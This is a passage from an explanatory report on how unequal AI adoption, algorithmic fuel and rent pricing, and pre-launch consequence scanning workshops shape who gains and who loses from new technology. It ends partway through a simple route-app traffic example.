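The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Denmark. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links official records to a survey of 18,000 people in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could help with the work. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. Users had earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, despite their shorter tenure.

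The same survey found that younger and less experienced workers used ChatGPT more. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), a review of adoption research, puts the difference at 0.6 percentage points per year of experience. Since novices also gain most in many trials, adoption could narrow the gap between new and experienced workers while widening the gap between men and women. Claims that adoption favours "the advantaged" therefore need to specify which group they mean.

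In the United States, adoption clearly rises with income. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Chatbot use was 66% in the upper income tier, 49% in the middle and 41% in the lower. Lower-income adoption was 62% of upper-income adoption, just under the two-thirds below which the gap in the Argentine experiment would widen.

The figures on education fall on both sides of that threshold. In the survey by Parikh and colleagues, US adults without a high-school diploma were 46% as likely as graduates to use AI more than rarely. Among the Argentine participants, 68% of the less educated group and 77% of the more educated group had used AI before the experiment, so the less educated were 88% as likely to have used it. But these participants belonged to online survey panels and had personal computers, and even the less educated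 had finished high school. Both surveys also count AI use for any purpose, not just for tasks like the one in the experiment, so they can't be used to predict whether a particular gap will narrow or widen. They do show that real differences in adoption are large enough to determine which happens.

Large companies are ahead of small ones in buying AI systems. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, compared US public companies with and without ChatGPT Enterprise, using data up to March 2026. Companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research and development. Some of the other companies probably used a competitor's product, and workers can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't bought one.

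This may be why *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found no sign that workplace size strengthened the link between having a job suited to AI and using it. A university-level education and a say in workplace decisions each did strengthen that link. Henseke used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI for work, ranging from under 3% to about 25% across countries.

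The gap in AI adoption between rich and poor countries is growing. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites Microsoft figures showing that adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. It also cites an estimate that adoption in countries whose main languages are scarce in AI training data is 20% lower than expected given factors such as income and internet access.

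### Whether the gender gap has narrowed

In the United States, the gender gap in whether people use chatbots at all has nearly closed. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women had used one in 2024, compared with 50% of men and 47% of women in February 2026. The wording of the question changed slightly between the surveys, but probably not enough to explain the gap's fall from 11 points to 3.

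OpenAI's data also point to a narrower gap. According to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025), the company estimated that as many as 80% of ChatGPT's users were men in the first weeks after its release. By June 2025, people with typically female names used it slightly more than those with male ones. Names are a rough guide to gender, but the change is large.

Older figures on the gender gap in AI use can mislead. *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (Jackson, 2025) reports on a review of 18 studies with more than 140,000 participants. Much of the data in such reviews comes from the first years after ChatGPT's release, when the gap was wider.

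Regular use is still unequal. In the Pew survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots daily, and 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity. Among employed adults, 40% of men and 35% of women used them for work tasks. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the 16-point gap in Denmark, but the Pew survey covers a different country and all occupations, so it doesn't show that the Danish gap has shrunk.

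The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) gives a less favourable picture. In its survey of more than 5,000 US adults, women were still more likely than men to have never used AI. Its separate desktop browsing data showed no statistically significant difference between men and women in whether they had ever used AI, so part of the survey gap may come from how people describe their own use. But among AI users in the browsing data, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools, compared with 2.9% for women.

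### Access, choice and skill

A tool can widen gaps between groups because some people can't get it, choose not to use it, or get less out of it. These causes can combine, but they call for different remedies.

Many barriers to access have little to do with price. Danish workers often said that their employer restricted ChatGPT or that they needed training first. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, employed women were less likely than men to report having training, mentoring or encouragement to use AI at work. The Argentine experiment required participants to have a personal computer, which excluded a slightly larger share of less educated people than of more educated people.

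Many people don't use AI tools even when they have access to them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most US occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people who do very similar work differ in whether they use it. Imas cites a study of about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, including retailers and banks as well as software companies, which found that only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm adopted them.

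Lack of interest seems to keep more people from using chatbots than lack of know-how. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Many also worried about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

Some people avoid AI because of its effects on society. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed surveys of 9,172 UK adults from 2023 and 2024. The gender gap in frequent personal use was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. The data cannot show that worry caused the lower use, since using AI may also make people worry about it less. But if worry was the cause, more training would not close the gap, and productivity figures alone would overstate what women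 who worry lose by not using AI.

Interest may also depend on how people come across a tool. After the Argentine experiment, the researchers offered to show the assistant to participants who had not had it. Of the less educated, 61% accepted, compared with 63% of the more educated. Differences in take-up by education may therefore come less from disliking AI than from working where it rarely comes up. This is weak evidence about people outside the experiment, since looking at a tool once takes far less effort than using it regularly.

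People who have the same access to a tool and use it about equally can still get different results because they do different things with it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* describes a Kenyan trial in which Otis and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based business adviser on WhatsApp. The others got standard business training guides. On average, the adviser had no statistically significant effect on a combined measure of profits and revenues. But performance rose by more than 15% among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well beforehand, and fell by nearly 10% among those whose businesses had been doing badly.

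Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Weaker performers more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can reduce profit without fixing anything. Stronger performers more often chose advice that suited their business. One used the adviser to plan for power cuts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafe. (Imas attributes the split instead to weaker performers asking about harder problems.)

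In the formula, a loss is a negative gain, so equal adoption cannot close a gap like this. If everyone in the earlier example used a tool that raised group A's score by 15% and lowered group B's by 10%, the scores would go from 60 and 40 to 69 and 36, and the gap would grow from 20 points to 33.

The Kenyan and Argentine results probably differ because the tasks were different. The Argentine participants had one problem to solve and all the information they needed, so they could do well by copying a good answer. Those who asked the assistant for a lot of help scored about the same however long they spent on the task. More educated participants gave it more detailed instructions, but this made only a modest difference. A Kenyan entrepreneur who got several plausible suggestions had to know which one suited the shop. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might give weaker performers fewer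 bad options.

A per-user trial can detect differences in skill if researchers report results for subgroups, as Otis and colleagues did. Without that breakdown, their trial would have suggested that the adviser made no difference to anybody. Researchers also have to choose the right subgroups. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students, mostly engineers, spend three days learning about language models with or without ChatGPT. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained most from using it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. A trial that reported results only by grades would therefore have missed the divide.

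Subgroup results cannot show whether some groups would have less access to the tool outside the trial, or would choose to use it less. Random assignment removes differences in access. Researchers can measure how many participants choose to use the tool, as they did in the Argentine trial, but only among people who have been given it free, with instructions. To forecast the gap between groups, they would have to combine each group's gains in the trial with separate data on how many people in that group adopt the tool in ordinary life.

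### Whether late adopters catch up

Imas describes two possible futures. In "catch-up", cheaper tools, training and support from employers spread AI to the people who gain most in trials. In "lock-in", early users build on their head start by improving their skills and reorganising their work around AI.

Suppose adoption in the earlier example rises from 60% to 90% in group A and from 15% to 60% in group B. If the gains stay at 15 points for group A and 30 for group B, the gap falls from 24.5 to 15.5, so the widening was temporary. But if practice has raised group A's gain from 15 points to 25, the gap is still 24.5, even though adoption has become much more equal.

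The closing of the US gender gap in chatbot use is good evidence that late adopters can catch up, at least in trying the tools. The gap in daily use shows that catching up in this way does not immediately make the benefits equal. Between countries, recent figures suggest that late adopters are not catching up. Henseke cites research finding that some countries, even among advanced economies, adopted earlier technologies decades after others, and that adoption came sooner where people had already adopted the previous technology.

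Early adopters are also using AI more heavily. Chatterji and colleagues found that firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating nearly four times as much text with it by March 2026. About half of the product's total growth over that period came from existing customers. This fits the compounding argument, but more text may not mean more benefit.

How long a head start lasts depends partly on how hard it is to learn to use AI well. In Anand and Idan's study, giving less knowledgeable students a map of the topics to learn made their results less uneven. If brief guidance like this works in general, latecomers could catch up quickly. Better models may also make some of the early users' techniques unnecessary. Business judgement, which seems to have been what mattered in Kenya, is probably harder to teach.

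A temporary gap could still have lasting effects. Someone who wins a promotion while few colleagues use AI may keep the higher salary after everyone has learned to use it. None of the surveys described here follows people long enough to show whether this happens. To tell whether late starters catch up or the early starters' advantage compounds, researchers would need to compare people who have used AI for the same length of time but started in different years. If late starters do as well after a year as early starters did after their first year, and the early starters have stopped improving, the gap should eventually close.

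## Petrol stations: pricing software that raised margins only when all rivals used it

A country's overall adoption share can matter less than whether a few neighbouring competitors have all adopted the same kind of tool. German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that it did not raise margins at stations with no local rival. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. (The margin here is the pump price, less tax, minus the wholesale price.)

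Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems, is one such program. A September 2020 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* describes how the program uses a station's past sales, its rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather to set prices that maximise profit, then learns from the resulting sales. Germany suits such software because stations there have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the data also let a program detect a rival's price cut almost at once.

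### Working out who had adopted

No public record shows which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices between 2016 and 2018. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list the four markers they used: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals' changes, and how much its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather.

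For each marker, they tested every week as a possible turning point and chose the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. Because a station might change one habit for many reasons, such as a new manager, they counted it as an adopter only if the turning points for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software in Germany, and chance coincidences would not cluster like that.

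Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station with a skilled manager or weakening competition might be more likely to adopt and more profitable anyway. The researchers therefore needed an instrument, something that changes adoption without otherwise affecting margins. They used adoption by the brand's headquarters. A brand can pay for software or train staff across its whole network, as some did with electronic payments in the 1990s, and it does not base that decision on conditions at any one station. Headquarters' decisions were not public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

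The instrument fails if brands that backed the software also changed something else in 2017 that affected margins, such as their general pricing policy. As a check, the researchers tried another instrument, the quality of local broadband, which the software needs. In the September 2020 draft, the resulting estimates had the same sign but were about five times as large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

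### Margins in different markets

In *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, Friberg (2024) gives the published article's figures. Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average, but the results behind that average differed greatly.

| Stations in the local market | Stations using the software | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
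| One | That station | None detected |
| Two or three | Some | None detected |
| Two or three | All | +3.1 cents a litre (36%) |

A driver filling a 50-litre tank in the last kind of market would pay about €1.55 more. Other figures for the same study circulate because the estimates changed between drafts. The estimated overall rise was 9% in both the September 2020 and January 2021 drafts, but the estimate for two-station markets went from 28% to 38%.

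The result for stations without rivals helps explain the others. If the software raised margins by forecasting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too. In the January 2021 draft, their highest prices fell after adoption. But only 526 of the 14,565 stations had no local rival, and if a fifth of those adopted the software, the estimate rests on about 100 stations and could miss a small increase. The threshold result does not cover most German stations, which face more rivals than the 4,215 stations in markets of two or three.

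In the published article, margins also rose gradually, reaching their new level more than a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. Most adoption happened in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, which left only a few months in which to observe the full effect.

### What a trial of one station would find

If a brand tested the software at one station in each of 100 two-station markets while the rival stations kept setting prices by hand, the German evidence suggests that average margins would not change. The brand would conclude that the software does not raise prices, and it would be right about markets with one adopter.

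This case is harder for per-user evaluation than the contest for twenty interviews. In that contest, each new user slightly lowered non-users' chances, so a very large study of non-users could have found early signs of harm. With the pricing software, margins don't rise until the last competitor adopts it, so even a study of the rival stations and their customers would probably find nothing before then. Extrapolating from low adoption therefore gives the wrong answer, however precise the measurements are.

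Suppose stations adopt the software at random, and margins rise by 3.1 cents in markets where every station has adopted it and stay the same elsewhere. If a share p of stations have adopted it, then p² of two-station markets and p³ of three-station markets have full adoption.

| Adoption share | Average rise, two-station markets | Average rise, three-station markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 cents | 0.02 cents |
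| 50% | 0.78 cents | 0.39 cents |
| 80% | 1.98 cents | 1.59 cents |
| 100% | 3.10 cents | 3.10 cents |

If stations adopted pricing software at random, going from 20% to 100% adoption would multiply the number of users by 5, but the average rise in margins by 25 in two-station markets and by 125 in three-station ones. Real adoption follows brands, so the harm would appear early in towns where all the local brands have bought software.

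A trial that gave the software to every station in some markets and to none in others could detect the effect, but only if it ran for well over a year. Evaluators would also have to count higher margins as a cost to drivers. All the stations gain in this case, so a supplier that measured only its customers' profits would report a success.

### How software might learn not to undercut

A station that cuts its price usually hopes to win customers before its rival responds. Say it earns €300 a day when both charge a high price, €500 a day while it alone is cheaper, and €100 a day once both are cheap. The cut brings in an extra €200 before profits drop if the rival takes a day to respond, but only about €0.70 if the rival responds in five minutes. A cut that is matched so quickly is hardly ever worthwhile, so both stations can keep prices high without an agreement.

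Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion* that pricing algorithms may learn to collude without communicating. Their best-known simulation used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. The algorithm keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest score, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the score according to the profit it makes. Nobody programmed the algorithms to cooperate, but according to Friberg's summary of the results, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other charged low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

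The German data fit this in some respects. Once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the January 2021 draft, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins also rose slowly, as one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn.

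However, the simulated algorithms learned far too slowly to be a literal model of German petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that they needed about a million steps, while German stations changed prices about once an hour. At that rate, learning would take about 114 years. Commercial software has a head start because it trains on past data, and newer methods learn faster, but nobody outside the companies knows how the German programs worked.

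### Other explanations

Prices can rise without any learned punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The retailer with daily changes charged 10% more for the same products than the fastest one. A slow seller that knows a fast one will beat any price it sets has little reason to cut, so the fast seller can charge more too. This explanation needs only one fast seller, so it does not easily account for a rise that appears only when every station has adopted the software.

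*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) explores another possible explanation, that the software misjudges demand. If two stations' programs often cut prices at the same time, neither station wins customers from the other. Each program may then underestimate how much drivers care about price, and so charge more. This effect would require both stations to use software, as in the German data. It would not by itself explain why the stations began matching price cuts so quickly.

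Simulated collusion may be partly an artefact. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets where different language models set prices, reviews work showing that algorithms can end up with high prices because they experimented too little to discover that undercutting pays. It also notes that most simulations involve two firms running the same algorithm, and that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

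Friberg's main doubt is about the data, because Assad and colleagues observed neither the software nor the date a station began using it. The programs may therefore have mostly followed fixed rules, such as "match any cut by the nearest rival", instead of learning. A fixed rule could produce the fast responses, but the year-long delay would then need another explanation. Perhaps managers took that long to notice that cuts no longer won customers.

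The method could also mislabel a station as an adopter when it was only reacting to a rival's new software. According to the September 2020 draft, the method found only one adopter in many two-station markets, which would rarely happen if this mistake were common. A harder problem is that the method classifies a market as fully adopting when every station's pricing behaviour changed. Something else that changed local competition might have raised margins in those markets as well. The instrument reduces this risk, but only a record of who bought which software could remove it. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities collect such records.

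### Swedish stations with known adoption dates

In Sweden, Friberg obtained the exact dates on which a handful of stations, all in one chain, switched to AI pricing from 2022. The stations began changing prices much more often and by smaller amounts. Their margins were somewhat lower than those of comparable stations, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand (Friberg 2025, *Pricing Algorithms*).

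This study is close to a per-user evaluation, and it has better adoption data than the German study. It does not contradict the German study, because hardly any of these stations would have faced a rival with AI pricing. Friberg warns against concluding that AI pricing is harmless, since harm may take time to develop and may depend on rivals also using pricing algorithms. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) also expects that competition could weaken if AI pricing spreads.

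Fixed-rule software was already common in Sweden, where three of the four big chains used it. In two-station markets, stations with such software responded to price cuts faster than those with manual pricing. Friberg found that prices differed little between pairings of software, but could not compare them with prices from before the software was introduced.

The German estimates may no longer describe the German market. Since 1 April 2026, stations there have been able to raise prices only once a day, at noon. DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026) compared the two weeks before and after the change and found that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre. The conflict with Iran was making oil prices volatile, so the rule may not have caused all of the increase. But the rule changes how stations can respond to each other's prices, and software that learned under the old system would have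 to learn again.

### Rent-setting software in the United States

Most legal action over pricing software has concerned rents. RealPage sells landlords software that recommends what to charge. The US Justice Department and renters accused it of using landlords' confidential data to help them raise rents together. Landlords do not normally know what their competitors' tenants have agreed to pay, whereas petrol stations can see each other's prices on a sign or an app.

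*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) describes research by Calder-Wang and Kim on pricing software for rental buildings. Buildings that used the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts than others in the same market, a sign that it helped them respond to demand. But where more buildings used it, rents were higher for adopters and non-adopters alike. A comparison of the two groups within one market would miss this spillover to non-adopters.

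However, in the theoretical model in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026), landlords who share occupancy data compete harder, because each can respond to the actual number of empty flats instead of the average. They also gain less from colluding when buildings are nearly full, since a full building cannot take a rival's tenants.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Rico (2025) reported that it included no damages and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and stop training its models on data from current leases. A court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords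 they can carry on mostly as before.

Renters have received more from their own lawsuit. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the case ended without a ruling on whether they had broken the law.

Harrington proposes a way to detect an unlawful agreement between a software supplier and its customers. In Harrington's model, adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated their decision to adopt, and does not depend on that number if each decided alone. The German pattern would look suspicious on this test, but Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software companies. The model assumes that the supplier designs the pricing rule, so it does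 not cover programs that learn to avoid undercutting after firms buy them. A defendant in a similar case about hotels hired Harrington after the research began.

The RealPage settlement would not prevent that kind of learning either, because German stations' software can work from public prices. Clark and Ershov note that adopting pricing software independently breaks no competition law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that regulators test algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that keep prices high by punishing rivals' price cuts. The tests would need to include rivals that also use algorithms, since the same program might look harmless against a station that sets prices by hand.

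## Consequence scanning: asking before launch what happens if everyone uses it

Pricing software had been in wide use at German petrol stations for about three years by the time researchers linked it to higher margins there. Consequence scanning is a workshop held before a product launches to look for such effects. The people building the product list what it might cause, good or bad, and decide what to do about it.

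The British think tank Doteveryone released consequence scanning in 2019. According to Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), many people who build technology could recognise problems in what they were making but had no set time or consistent way to raise them. Doteveryone therefore designed the workshop to be added to the regular meetings of "agile" teams, which develop software in short cycles with frequent reviews.

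### A session step by step

Digital Catapult recommends inviting people from beyond the core team to a consequence scanning session, including user researchers and staff from security, risk, marketing, customer service and policy. A small start-up can invite friends and peers.

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* sets out two phases. In the first, a facilitator explains the focus of the session and posts up the intended consequences. Participants then quietly write down the consequences the product might have, both intended and unintended. Working alone makes it easier for junior staff to disagree with senior ones. Participants post their notes, group similar ones and get a second quiet period to add ideas suggested by other people's notes.

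In the second phase, participants sort the consequences into three categories. "Act" is for those the team can deal with itself, "influence" for those that depend on people it can reach, and "monitor" for those outside its control. Participants then vote on which positive consequences to focus on and which consequences to mitigate. Both groups can include intended and unintended consequences. Finally, participants discuss what the team can change, and someone takes responsibility for each action.

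The main record of consequence scanning is a log of the answers and the people responsible, which feeds into the team's usual task list. In *Result!* (2022), a software tester who had attended a practice session pointed out that the log has no entry for who a consequence affects. This is a serious gap for effects that depend on adoption, because the people who lose out are often not users.

According to Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning*, Sam Brown, who created the method while at Doteveryone, says a consequence scanning session should never exceed 45 minutes to an hour. Thoughtworks' *Responsible tech playbook* (2021) instead recommends an hour and a half to two hours, because a shorter session can feel rushed.

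### Noise complaints in Hackney

The British charity mySociety runs FixMyStreet, a service that lets residents report problems such as potholes. In 2020, its company SocietyWorks was working with Hackney Council in London to add noise complaints to FixMyStreet Pro, the version it sells to councils. In *What is consequence scanning?*, mySociety explains that it adopted the method because these reports would be about people instead of things.

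Some noise complaints are also complaints about antisocial behaviour. SocietyWorks' *Better noise reports* (2020) describes a risk of stigmatising vulnerable people and families, which a more efficient online service could make much worse. An ordinary user test would show whether residents could complain quickly and easily, but it would leave out the people they complained about, who might never use the tool. The harm could also grow with adoption, since a family may cope with one complaint but not with complaints from half the street.

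A SocietyWorks designer ran workshops with the council to consider the service from the viewpoints of staff, residents and the wider community. The version of the method that mySociety describes has separate questions for each group. It also includes causal mapping, in which participants draw how one consequence leads to another so they can find where a single change would prevent several problems.

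SocietyWorks had made separate prototypes for ordinary noise complaints and for complaints about antisocial behaviour. Its *Noise sprint notes* (2020) reports that the noise tool went ahead as an add-on to FixMyStreet Pro. The antisocial behaviour part moved more slowly, with further consultation planned with the council's noise enforcement team.

It is hard to say how much of this caution came from the workshops. Stigma is the only specific harm that SocietyWorks names, and Hackney's staff already knew about it. The workshops may mainly have given the staff a chance to insist on more research.

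### Wider use as the topic of a session

Government services use GOV.UK Forms to create online forms. *Consequence scanning* (2023) describes how the team behind the platform spent an hour considering what could go well or badly once it was open to all government services. The prompts included who might not benefit, who would be accountable when something went wrong, and what unforeseen uses there might be. Participants voted on the riskiest outcomes, and the team later sorted the work into now, next and later.

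The business software company Salesforce also uses the method. Its *Build with Intention Toolkit* (2021) describes an adapted version with a 60-minute workshop and a 30-minute follow-up. Participants list consequences in advance, then place them on a grid that separates intended from unintended and positive from negative. Organisers also have to consider whose views are missing.

The toolkit's practice case is a smart toilet that can detect pregnancy, disease and drug use. A data company offers free health insurance to anyone who installs one and shares the results. A group could fill all four quarters of the grid with consequences for people who accept the offer, yet never consider that if nearly everyone accepted, insurers could start to treat refusal as a sign of illness.

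### Why the standard questions can miss adoption

Brown's demonstration for Safety Tech Network shows how consequence scanning can miss effects that depend on adoption. Participants considered a children's online game that lets players post photos of themselves with their high scores on social media. They listed risks such as predators, future use of the children's data, addictive behaviour and the need to moderate images. Most of these could harm a child even if no other child used the feature. "Creating a competitive culture" came closest to an effect that depends on adoption, but nobody listed what would happen to a child who didn't post photos when the rest of the class did.

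Doteveryone's kit includes an optional prompt about universal use. Salesforce's *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* words it as a question about how communities would be affected "if everyone in the world were doing this". A team that uses this prompt may well think of homogenisation or an arms race. But the prompt directs attention away from stratification, because if everyone uses a tool, there are no non-users to fall behind and no differences in take-up between groups.

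*The Tarot Cards of Tech*, a deck of discussion cards from the design company Artefact, comes closer to addressing partial adoption. One card, "The Smash Hit", has questions about what happens when 100 million people use a product and how a community might change if 80% of its residents did, but not about which residents would be in the other 20%.

Other exercises help participants follow a chain of effects. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a foresight body within the Canadian government, published a guide to an 85-minute "cascade diagram" session. Participants spend 10 minutes on the direct consequences of a change and 30 minutes on what those lead to, up to fourth-order consequences. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026) used a similar workshop method, Future Ripples, to explore technology that lets people touch each other at a distance. These methods suit spillovers,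 which often arise because other people respond to a tool's first effects.

### A constructed session for a cover-letter tool

In this invented example, a company plans to add an AI cover-letter writer to a job site where each job attracts 50 applications. The team lists intended and unintended consequences: better letters, less time spent writing, false claims about experience and leaks of personal data. All of these could occur with a single user. The facilitator then adds questions about adoption.

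| Added prompt | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| What happens at 1% use? | There is one assisted letter for every two jobs. Users stand out and employers notice nothing. |
| What happens at 30% use? | About 15 of the 50 letters are assisted. Employers start to distrust tailored letters, including those people wrote themselves. |
| What happens at 95% use? | Only two or three letters are unassisted. Employers rely on past work instead, which hurts newcomers. |
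| Who adopts first and last? | People who apply often and can afford the fee come first. Occasional applicants and people who distrust AI come last. |
| What do non-users lose? | A careful letter no longer sets them apart. |
| What do rivals do in response? | Other job sites launch similar tools. Applicants send more letters, and employers buy software to screen them. |
| What would make the tool hard to withdraw? | Subscribers pay for it, applicants are out of practice at writing, and a rival's tool would replace it. |

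Some of these answers suggest changes to the design. The tool could prompt applicants for a relevant detail about their past work before drafting a letter, so that letters still contain some information about the person. The company could make the tool free for people with no work history on the site. It could also talk to employers about other ways for newcomers to show their skills, such as a short paid task.

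The answers also show what the team needs to measure. Before launch, it should record how strongly good letters predict callbacks and successful work. This relationship is part of the baseline without the tool, Y(0, 0) in the earlier notation, which the team can't observe once the tool has spread. The team could also use the log to assign a named person to check whether unassisted letters still earn callbacks when a fifth of letters come from the tool.

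The example in the table benefits from hindsight, because tailored letters did lose much of their value on Freelancer.com. It shows what the prompts draw attention to, but a real team in early 2023 might have answered them differently, for instance by predicting that better letters would help employers find the right person.

### Evidence that such exercises work

The published evidence on consequence scanning is mostly favourable comments from people who have tried it. About three months after the release, Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves* quoted a chief executive who said it had highlighted future issues, and a survey respondent who found the process very helpful. These comments suggest that people find the sessions worthwhile, but they don't show whether the participants' predictions come true. To test the predictions, researchers would have to keep the logs from many sessions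 and compare them with what happened after launch, including harms that nobody had listed.

There is better evidence that examples help people think of more harms. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes an online catalogue of about 5,700 summaries of undesirable consequences that a language model extracted from articles about technology. Nine computer science researchers first listed consequences of a broad field, such as social media, from memory and an online search. They then used the catalogue to add an average of seven more. In a second study, six researchers each used it to find several consequences relevant to their own projects, in less than 15 minutes on average.

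Language models can also suggest harms directly. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people writing instructions for an AI application, such as a translator. The tool shows news about related incidents and uses a language model to propose possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. In a study, the 42 participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. It also encouraged them to consider effects on people who don't use the application, and harms that lead to further harms.

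Pang and colleagues were less optimistic about relying on a model alone, because prompting one for negative consequences had given rather generic results in earlier work. Both tools date from early 2024, and current models would probably give more specific answers. But a longer or more specific list is not necessarily more accurate, and neither study tested whether the harms people identified occurred later.

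Past incidents are also a poor guide to some effects of adoption, because articles and incident databases mostly record harms that somebody noticed and could blame on a technology. No newspaper would report the tiny loss that each new user imposed on every other applicant competing for the twenty interviews. A language model could still suggest this kind of harm if asked the adoption questions from the table.

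Many researchers don't use exercises like these. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers, and none was actively using such tools, although researchers were eager to consider the consequences of their work.

### Limits of the method and the case for using it

A session produces hypotheses, not estimates. A team can predict that employers will trust letters less, but it can't work out from discussion whether the value of a good letter will fall by 5% or 50%, or at what adoption share. Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unclear. For example, staff at a petrol company might reasonably have predicted that faster pricing software would intensify competition and lower prices. A simulation can estimate the size of an effect, but only by adding assumptions about how people behave.

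The results also depend on who takes part. Future non-users are hard to invite because nobody knows yet who they will be, and colleagues who stand in for them may misjudge their views. An applicant who takes pride in writing letters would probably see the threat from the cover-letter tool sooner than its developers would.

In the sorting step, a team can honestly place most effects of adoption under "monitor", because they depend on rivals, employers and millions of users. Salesforce's toolkit recommends concentrating the discussion on "act" and "influence", which could leave the largest effects without a plan. A trigger like the one in the constructed log, with a named person and a specific adoption share, would at least commit someone to checking.

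Even when a team foresees a harm, the decision usually stays with people who want to launch. Consequence scanning gives outsiders no power to stop a product. If each company gains by launching regardless of what its rivals do, a team may expect an arms race and join it anyway. Separate ethics bodies often have limited power too. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022) describes an advisory council at Salesforce that helped shape recommendations on how customers could use the company's products, but the co-chief executives made the final decisions.

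The best argument for consequence scanning is that it takes little time and can be done while a design is still easy to change. With ten participants, Salesforce's 60-minute workshop and 30-minute follow-up take 15 hours of staff time, plus preparation. A randomised trial usually needs a working tool, and a study of widespread use has to wait until many people have adopted the tool. By then, customers may depend on it and rivals may have copied it.

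Digital Catapult advises holding a session before people become attached to their ideas, but mySociety warns that if the idea is too vague, the consequences will be too general to help. The GOV.UK Forms team also found the method less useful for undefined ideas. A good time for the cover-letter tool's session would be after the company has decided what information the tool will use and who can have it, but before engineers have built it.

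## Agent-based simulation: drivers who follow the same route app

A team in a consequence scanning session might predict that a route app will fill quiet streets with traffic. An agent-based simulation can estimate how many users that would take. In this kind of computer model, many simulated individuals, or agents, follow rules and affect each other. Researchers set the share of agents who use a tool, so they can compare no adoption with full adoption even before the tool is released. Route apps suit this method because each driver's journey time depends on the routes other drivers choose.

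### Two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every morning. The main road takes 30 minutes however many people use it. A side street takes 15 + s/20 minutes when s drivers use it, and only app users know about it. The drivers on the side street save s × (15 − s/20) minutes in total.

| Drivers on the side street | Minutes each takes | Minutes each saves | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
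| 1 | 15.05 | 14.95 | 15 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 1,125 |
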